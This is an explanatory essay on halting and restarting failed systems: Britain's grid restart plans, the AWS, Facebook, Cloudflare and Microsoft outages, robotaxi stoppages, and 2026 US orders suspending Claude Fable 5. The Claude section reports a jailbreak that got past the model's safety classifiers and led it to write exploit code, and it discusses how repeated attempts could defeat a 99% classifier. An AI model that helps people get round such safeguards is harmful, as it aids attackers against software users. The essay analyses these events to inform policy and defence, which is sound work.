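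NESO measures these limits against peak demand, which is well above demand on a mild spring day, so they are less generous than they look next to Spain's 99.95% in under 19 hours. All of Britain's links to other countries are direct-current cables, and many older converters need a live grid at both ends, so they can't help restart a dead one. According to the Energy Institute, Britain has relied on contracted power stations and interconnectors for restarts, and NESO is now adding other technologies, some on local networks. Generators without a restart contract must also take tests, including one of how quickly they can reconnect.

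The first few hours may be the hardest part. NESO has divided the country into seven regions, each with local plans to spread power from a station that can start alone. In its consultation on the *Assurance Framework 2026–27*, it asked the owners of the main lines whether they were confident they could start at least two of these plans in each region within two and a half hours. Portugal's first station took over an hour longer.

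A question in a consultation is not evidence that the companies will miss the target. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024) explains that NESO has to report on its preparations to Ofgem every year. The standard requires NESO to have the capability and arrangements in place, so it can probably comply on paper by 31 December. It is much less certain that a real restart would meet the 24-hour limit, because Britain has never had to restart its whole grid, and South Australia had contracts and successful tests too, which did not guarantee a successful restart.

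## Cloud outages at Amazon and Facebook: when repair depends on the failed system

Large internet companies can face the same problem as a power station that needs electricity to start, because their engineers often repair a service with tools that run on it. When Facebook's internal network failed on 4 October 2021, the engineers also lost many of their tools, and the outage lasted almost six hours, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, fixed a fault in a little over two and a half hours but took almost 12 more to recover.

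The Domain Name System (DNS) turns the name of a service, such as facebook.com, into the numeric address that computers use to reach it. If DNS gives no answer, other computers can't find the service, even when its machines are running normally.

### How Amazon's database lost its address

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and also uses to run many of its other services. The machines that handle its traffic change all the time, so AWS relies on software to keep the DNS records up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how this software works. One program regularly writes a new plan, which lists the addresses to use. Three independent copies of a second program put the plans into effect. Late on 19 October, two of those copies interfered with each other:

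1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planning program wrote many newer plans, and the second copy quickly applied the latest one.
3. The first copy finally reached DynamoDB's main record for northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
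4. The second copy started its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that the first copy had just put into use.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main domain name in northern Virginia therefore had no address. The deletion also left the records inconsistent, so none of the copies could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

AWS ran three copies so that updates would continue if one failed, but this accident could happen only because there was more than one copy. This illustrates Perrow's complaint that backups add complexity. A second check just before each change would probably have prevented the accident.

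Clean-up software is risky because its job is to delete things. In February 2026, a clean-up job at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

### Why recovery took longer than the repair

These are the main times from AWS:

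| Pacific time, 20 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes brought back important internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finished restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limited new work for the service that starts virtual machines |
| 5:28 a.m. | Some new virtual machines started again |
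| 10:36 a.m. | New machines got working network connections without long delays |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers began to relax the limits |
| 1:50 p.m. | The service that starts virtual machines had fully recovered |
| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ended, by AWS's definition |

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run many of them. Customers rent them through EC2, an AWS service. Those already running kept running throughout the outage, but customers couldn't start new ones for hours.

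To start a virtual machine, EC2 needs a *lease* on a physical server, a temporary record that its management software is in touch with that server. The software renews each lease with a check every few minutes. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases began to run out after 11:48 p.m. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the software tried to set up new leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and every failed attempt created more work, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

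Overloaded software can keep working at full speed without setting up any more leases. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it can set up 1,000 leases a minute and that a request expires after five minutes. It can then give leases to 4,000 waiting servers in four minutes. But if 20,000 are waiting, the first 5,000 get leases and the other 15,000 requests expire. New requests for those servers join the queue behind the expired ones. If the software has to work through the expired requests first, it takes 15 minutes to reach the new ones, which have also expired by then. If engineers instead clear the queue and let in 4,000 servers at a time, all 20,000 can have leases in 20 minutes.

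AWS's engineers did something similar, though they had no established procedure for it and first tried several other measures. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the management software, which emptied the queues. A little over an hour later, every server had a lease. Because of the limits, EC2 kept refusing some customers' requests until the afternoon, but without them the software had made no headway for almost two hours. Grid operators reconnect customers in blocks for much the same reason.

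The next bottleneck was the system that distributes network settings, which each new virtual machine needs before it can communicate. From 6:21 a.m. this system had its own backlog, so customers could start a machine that then couldn't connect to anything. The backlog took until 10:36 a.m. to clear.

The missing network settings also disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines. An automatic health check removes any machine that doesn't respond. During the outage it tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines repeatedly failed the check, then passed and returned to service. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays caused the system to remove more capacity. A protective device had made a shortage worse, as the relays did in Ohio and Spain. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removals, which restored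 enough working capacity to the load balancers.

### What else stopped

Many of the services that failed had no obvious connection to a database in Virginia. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), the messaging app Signal was down for hours, and the outage also hit Amazon's own video and music streaming. Some callers to companies that run their call centres on Amazon Connect heard a busy tone or silence.

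The outage also affected other regions. Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, had a defect that made it contact Virginia to look up certain users, wherever in the world they were. For about an hour and a half, those users couldn't run queries in any region. Some Redshift systems in Virginia needed replacement machines that EC2 couldn't start, and AWS did not finish repairing those systems until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the outage officially ended.

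Customers couldn't report problems through AWS's support website until 2:40 a.m. The site had moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because a system that held account information gave it wrong answers. The site's designers had planned for that system failing to respond, but not for it responding incorrectly.

### Why Amazon switched off the automation everywhere

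After the outage, AWS disabled the planning program worldwide, along with the program that applied its plans. The flaw was in the software's design, so two copies could have interfered with each other in the same way in another region. AWS said it would fix the flaw and add protections against wrong plans before turning the automation back on.

This deliberate halt had a very wide scope, but it probably did little harm at first, because DNS records keep working when nobody updates them. Such a halt becomes less safe over time, as machines fail and traffic grows, and somebody has to change the records another way. The accident was unlikely to recur on any given day, but another one could have disrupted customers for many more hours, so the break-even rule favours a halt when stopping does so little harm.

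AWS also planned to test recovery from a mass loss of leases, limit new work based on queue length, and restrict how much capacity a load balancer can lose when health checks fail.

### Facebook's engineers lose their way in

In its first statement, quoted by Krebs on Security (2021), Facebook blamed a faulty change to the settings of its network equipment. The next day, Facebook (2021) explained in a longer engineering post that somebody had issued a command during routine maintenance to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the private network that connects the company's data centres. The command cut every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool that was supposed to block such mistakes, but a bug in the tool let the command through.

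Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quoted a security expert who found it alarming that so much could depend on one tool. That criticism seems fair. Checks on commands will sometimes fail, and a separate limit on how much of the network one command can disconnect would have given Facebook a second safeguard. Microsoft had a similar accident in California on 23 July 2026. It checked that maintenance would leave a working route into its data centres, but its automated systems then isolated extra devices that the check had not covered, and the region lost outside connections for five hours (Cooter, 2026, *Microsoft's Californian outage*).

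A safety rule then made Facebook's outage worse. The company's DNS servers sit in smaller facilities around the world, and each facility announces to the rest of the internet how to reach it. If a facility loses contact with the data centres, it stops making these announcements. This is sensible when the fault is local, because users can reach another facility instead. But with the whole backbone down, every facility lost contact and stopped its announcements at once, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

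AWS's planned limit on how much its load balancers can remove addresses the same weakness. If most of a system fails a health check at once, removing everything that failed is unlikely to help. A similar limit would not have reconnected Facebook's data centres, but it could have kept the company's DNS servers reachable.

The loss of DNS disabled many of the tools that engineers normally used to investigate outages. CircleID (2021) reported that an employee had told NBC News there was "no internal tooling" and that "everyone is just sort of standing around". The engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too, though Facebook's post did not explain why. A backup network is little use if the same fault can disable both it and the main network.

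Facebook therefore had to send people to the data centres. Security measures made the buildings hard to enter, and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access. Staff needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could work on the servers.

Facebook argued that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. This reasonably justifies strict access controls, since an easy way in during an emergency would also help an attacker. But it is a weak argument for repair tools that stop working without DNS, because that dependence did not obviously protect anyone.

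### Turning Facebook back on slowly

After restoring the backbone, the engineers did not switch everything on at once, because the returning traffic might have caused new crashes. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed caches, which hold frequently used data for quick access.

Phones and computers kept trying to connect to Facebook during the outage. Cloudflare received 30 times as many DNS queries as usual, according to Popular Science.

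Facebook brought its services back gradually and had no further large failures, which it credited to its "storm" drills, in which staff deliberately take a service, a data center or a whole region offline. But staff had never practised losing the entire backbone, and gaining access, which they had not rehearsed, took most of the recovery time. AWS had no established procedure for its backlog of leases, and bringing its services back went less smoothly.

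### Does independent access solve the problem?

The lesson from both outages is that repair tools and emergency access must not depend on the system they are meant to repair. The evidence for this is much stronger for Facebook than for AWS. Important internal tools at AWS came back 87 minutes into the outage, so losing them delayed recovery by at most that long, while the backlogs delayed it by almost 12 hours.

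Cloudflare had an outage on 18 November 2025, a month after Amazon's. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that a faulty database query doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The software that handles customers' traffic couldn't load the larger file and failed, so visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours.

Cloudflare's customers can change their settings through an online dashboard, but most couldn't log in during the outage, so they couldn't use it to route traffic around Cloudflare. The login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's own check that a visitor is human, which had also failed. Logins recovered at about 1:10 p.m. UTC, after staff had bypassed the failing software for some internal services. Logins failed again at 2:40 p.m., ten minutes after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard.

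So the lesson holds for Cloudflare's customers, but locked-out staff don't explain most of the delay. Engineers at first suspected an attack. The software produced a new file every five minutes, and some of these files were good, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's public status page, which didn't depend on its network, also went down by coincidence, and this made an attack seem more likely. Independent systems can still fail at the same time, which may confuse engineers more because they know the systems are separate.

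Cloudflare also found problems with access to its own systems. InfoQ (2026) reported that circular dependencies had slowed the company's response to past outages, and that it was changing its tools and "break glass" procedures, which override its normal security rules in an emergency. Cloudflare had finished revising those procedures by May 2026.

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 suggests that engineers need much more than independent access to repair a failed system. The outage began on 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026). A hidden software defect made servers freeze under heavy load, and each frozen server's traffic moved to the others. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in an important gateway had stopped responding. If a gateway has only a fifth of its servers left, each must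 carry five times its usual traffic. Published accounts do not blame the delay on engineers losing their tools.

Servers that came back online received a backlog of traffic and failed again. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reported that Microsoft's automatic recovery was not designed for a failure this broad, and that its usual methods for reversing a change couldn't quickly undo one made in July. Engineers had to take large groups of servers out of service, repair them and restart them before letting traffic return. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, recovered sooner because it could move to other equipment, while the email service behind Outlook could not.

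Customers also need emergency systems that do not depend on the cloud. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that chlorine warnings failed to get through at a German theme park hotel during the outage and that 15 guests were injured. A siren wired directly to the chlorine sensor would not have needed Microsoft's servers.

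## Robotaxis: when stopping in place is not safe

An engineer can take a faulty server out of service without obstructing anyone, but a driverless car that stops in the road can obstruct traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, stopped at junctions and blocked buses, firefighters and an ambulance. The cars were following a cautious rule to wait for a person's answer when the software was unsure.

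### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car's safe state is called the *minimal risk condition*, a term from a standard by the engineering association SAE. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) explains that it covers where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip cannot or should not continue. Under the standard's levels of automation, a robotaxi is normally level 4, which means it must be able to reach this condition without a human driver when operating within set limits, such as one city.

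California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules, defines the condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. (The Department of Motor Vehicles, or DMV, licenses driverless cars.) A car parked at the kerb fits this definition, and so could a car stopped in the middle of a junction. The adopted rules in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* require companies to explain how a failing car would move clear of traffic lanes, but only "to the extent practicable".

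Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for a minimum standard for four years. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, which means a person must be ready to take over. International rules have a similar gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to amend a United Nations text, notes that companies need not report a car that reaches the minimal risk condition in an unsafe place.

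Remote staff are supposed to help when the software is unsure. A *remote driver* steers and brakes from a distance, while a *remote assistant* only gives the car advice or a new goal. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before crossing.

### Cruise: the car that should have stayed still

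Pulling over can be much more dangerous than stopping in a lane. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

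The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and pulling out of traffic would normally be sensible after one. It didn't detect that she was under the car, and nobody checked before the car moved. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

Less than two months earlier, on 10 August, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, had authorised Cruise and Waymo to continue their services, as CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) records. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had played officials a video of the collision without pointing out the dragging, which some of them may have missed because of a poor internet connection.

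Two days later Cruise stopped driverless trips across the United States. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash, and its chief executive resigned. In December it cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

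Cruise could repair the software fault within weeks, so the fault explains only part of this. Regulators rely on the company's account of what went wrong to decide how much of a fleet to stop. Once they distrust that account, it is hard to justify stopping only part of the fleet.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The power cut began with a fire at an electricity substation and affected nearly a third of the city. The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the CPUC and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

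| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detected the first dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants rose far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | A dispatcher sent out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then delayed by 40 minutes |
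| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers asked Waymo to move a car that was keeping a fire crew from a burning building |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city received the largest number of reports |

For the first five hours the cars had few problems. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told a city hearing that the scale of the blackout and the software's caution at fully dark signals created "a unique challenge" as the outage lasted into the evening. In its first public explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and said that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog.

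Waymo at first kept its figures confidential. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, it acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it disclosed that 829 of its cars drove in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion.

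The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars. It also wrote that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which fits Waymo's percentage.

The 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it doesn't measure how long the cars were stopped. A car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after 50. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

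The city's records are incomplete too, because its staff had more urgent work than recording robotaxi incidents. They show 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved public transport, and one delayed a bus or tram by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four.

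When Waymo suspended the service, it could refuse new passengers immediately, but hundreds of cars still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out to reach a parking place or depot, and they might need help on the way. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

### Why one safe stop becomes unsafe in a crowd

A company that runs 800 cars can plan for ordinary breakdowns. If each car independently has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment, about eight will need it at once, and more than 20 almost never will. This calculation doesn't hold in a blackout, because all the cars have the same problem at the same time.

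Suppose that 600 robotaxis are in a blackout and that each moving car reaches a dark junction every three minutes. There are 20 remote assistants, who need 30 seconds per request and can therefore answer 40 a minute. The result depends on how often the software requests an answer:

| Share of crossings with a request | Cars standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 10 | 30 seconds |
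| 25% | 120 | 3 minutes |
| 50% | 360 | 9 minutes |

The queue keeps growing until so many cars are stuck that the rest send no more than 40 requests a minute. These numbers are invented, partly because Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

Robotaxis can also block one another, as Smith noticed, so staff may have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the software treats every car separately. If the jam doubles the time each request takes, the number of stationary cars in the 25% case rises from 120 to 360, and the wait rises to 18 minutes.

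When several robotaxis stop at once, they can also block the routes other road users would take around them. An ambulance can usually pass one stopped car or take the next street. If several cars stop across a junction, or one stops at each of several junctions, the ambulance may have no clear route, and the crews who come to retrieve the cars have to drive through the same traffic.

Waymo was short of hotline staff as well as remote assistants. City dispatchers called its hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The calls came about once every ten minutes on average, so two or three people dedicated to the city's calls could probably have dealt with most of them promptly. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. The fire brigade became the fallback for the driverless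 cars, "a default roadside assistance" in the words of the city's emergency chief, quoted by The Voice of San Francisco.

The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If the cars had lost contact with remote staff, adding more staff would not have helped, though Waymo blamed the delays on the number of requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, called the stoppage an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. His explanation fits the evidence better than a failure of driving skill, since the cars had handled the same dark traffic lights for hours.

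### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo now has an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, which could have avoided much of the 55-minute delay between the surge and the suspension. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there need fewer confirmations. In the example above, reducing requests from 50% of crossings to 10% would remove the queue without extra assistants. But people would then check fewer crossings, so the change is an improvement only if the software's judgement is good enough. At the hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had also improved hotline training and begun to prioritise urgent problems.

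A blackout setting won't necessarily help with the next emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Another expert, Cummings, wanted the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to iTiger's article of the same title.

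California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which it describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to manual controls. Local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The rules also set standards for remote staff and let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds without suspending its whole permit. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

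The 30-second rule addresses an obvious failure. The two-minute rule may achieve less, because a car that is waiting for an answer or stuck behind another robotaxi cannot leave on command. On the night of the blackout, the city sent two messages, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., asking companies to avoid the area of the burning building. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about the car blocking the street.

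San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current review of the rules. This is hard to accept after an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. A commissioner's proposed decision in September covered matters such as permits and airports but had no section on emergency planning, though the review remained open.

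Regulators also have to consider the risk from the human drivers who would replace the robotaxis. Waymo told the city hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, keeping the whole fleet off the road for months could cause more injuries than it prevents. Regulators would then have a good reason to prefer narrow restrictions, though operators would still be responsible for answering their hotlines.

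### More mass stoppages in 2026

Robotaxis in Wuhan, China, stopped without a blackout on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 cars run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, froze at about the same time, according to Gioino (2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent out traffic officials with company staff, according to Caixin Global (2026).

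Firstpost reported that police suspected a "system failure" and said passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. But Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions online videos of other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind. On an elevated road, staying in the car and getting out can both be dangerous.

Waiting can also turn a temporary stop into a breakdown. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that around 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that another Waymo car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. California's two-minute rule was only days old, and a car with a flat battery cannot move even if ordered to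 leave an area.

Waymo's most recent halt, in November 2026, was narrower. After California banned its cars from freeways, the company temporarily restricted freeway driving across the United States, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). No car has to stop in traffic for a halt like this, because the software can plan routes on other roads.

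## Two government orders to stop using Claude models in 2026

People may have come to depend on a language model by the time it is stopped. In 2026 the US government twice ordered people to stop using versions of Claude, the AI model sold by the San Francisco company Anthropic. In February and March it told its own agencies and the military to remove Claude within about six months, because Anthropic would not drop two restrictions on how they used it. The military took about seven months to stop using it. In June the government barred foreigners from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone's access that evening. Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks.

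### The June shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, so that they could find weaknesses in software before attackers did.

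Fable 5's protections include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting past such safeguards, typically by wording a request in an unusual way. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud business, found one soon after the release. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House.

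| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The government's order arrived, and Anthropic began to cut off all users |
| 26 June | The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned for users worldwide |

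The order was an export control, a type of rule that normally limits what companies can sell abroad. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, announced that the company was therefore removing both models for all customers. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

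### Was the trigger good enough?

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic wrote that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over this. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop all the leading companies from releasing new models.

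Anthropic later gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5.

If that is right, the halt did very little good. Suppose attackers could find 100 vulnerabilities a week with a jailbroken Fable 5 and 95 with the best model still on sale. Switching off Fable 5 would then prevent only five discoveries a week. In the break-even rule, *h* should therefore be the extra harm a model does beyond what people could do without it. For the tasks in Amazon's report, this seems to have been close to zero.

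Anthropic was judging its own product, though, and its first account was incomplete. Its statement of 12 June mentioned vulnerabilities but not exploit code, which Anthropic did not bring up until its post of 30 June. The company may not have known about the code on the first evening, but regulators who remember Cruise's video have good reason to want their own evidence. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the improved safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

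The government's side is harder to assess because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department probably relied on its power to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but none of them was this broad. Some people suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon.

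There is still a reasonable case for the order. Apart from its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Somebody had got past those safeguards within three days of the release. An official who heard this on a Friday afternoon could not know how large a gap the technique opened. The judges in the London nickel case accepted that someone can stop a market before understanding what has gone wrong with it. But the nickel price had doubled overnight publicly, whereas almost nobody could check the evidence against Fable 5. Two weeks is long enough to put some of that evidence in writing.

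The trigger also had no threshold. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it lets people do beyond what other tools already allow
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

The Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. The scale is a sensible idea and would help officials tell a nuisance from an emergency. But the companies drafting it include those whose models it would keep on sale, so someone independent should do the scoring.

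### An order about foreigners that stopped everyone

The order's scope did not fit the problem. If Fable 5's safeguards were weak, an American could get past them as easily as a Canadian. A ban on foreigners would have left the supposed fault in place for much of the public, while locking out many people who had no interest in attacking anything. The government most likely based the order on nationality because export law was the tool it had.

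Nobody could carry out the order as written, because stopping a system for some users and not others requires a way to tell them apart, and Anthropic had never needed to know its customers' citizenship. The electricity company in northern Ohio had a similar difficulty in 2003, when it could disconnect only a few of its districts remotely. In both cases, a narrower halt would have required equipment or records prepared beforehand.

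A different partial halt might have worked. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic now sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. It could perhaps have done this with every request about software security for two weeks, leaving Fable 5 available for other tasks, such as writing essays or planning holidays. This would have depended on classifiers that the government had just been told were faulty, so officials might have refused, and the order left no time to ask them.

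The government had the authority to order a halt but depended on Anthropic to carry it out. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. A company that contested the order before complying, or that was outside American jurisdiction, could have kept its model running for much longer.

### Who had a fallback

Fable 5 was in a safe state, in a narrow sense, as soon as Anthropic cut off access. A model that nobody can reach does no further harm and, unlike a nuclear reactor, needs no cooling after shutdown. But keeping access cut off hurt the people who had been using it.

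Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8, another Claude model, or a competitor such as GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days. Few customers could have built anything important around it in that time, and whatever they had used on 8 June was still available. The halt would have been much more disruptive if the model had been on sale for a year.

The cyber-defenders with access to Mythos 5 probably lost the most. Anthropic had given them that model because no other was as good at finding weaknesses in software. Just Security notes that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to check critical systems. Mythos 5 was so new that much of that work must have begun with an earlier version, Mythos Preview. The order did not cover other Anthropic models, so some of these users may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview. Still, the order was meant to keep a hacking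 tool away from attackers and also took it from defenders, and foreign defenders waited longer than American ones to get it back.

Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The US government is evidently worried about its own dependence too. A week earlier, the president had issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system they depend on.

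### How the models came back

The restart took place in stages, beginning with the more dangerous version, Mythos 5, which the government let a set of US organisations use again on 26 June. This order makes sense because Anthropic knew who those users were and what they wanted the model for, so the disputed safeguards weren't needed.

Fable 5 followed on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic restored it first on its own website and services, and a little later for customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including the foreign ones.

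The delay in switching the models back on came from reviewing Amazon's report, satisfying the government and training a new classifier. There is no sign that switching them back on was technically hard. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may reveal something, but not enough to help an attacker.

A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts gives weaker protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, though, and the classifier is one of several layers of protection. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which should catch someone who tries the same trick 100 times.

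However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. As an invented example, suppose programmers send a million requests a day, 100 of them use the Amazon technique, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would stop at least 99 of the bad requests and about 5,000 more harmless ones. Opus 4.8 answers those 5,000 instead, so the harm is fairly mild, but it would be a poor trade if they got no answer at all.

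### Removing Claude from the US military

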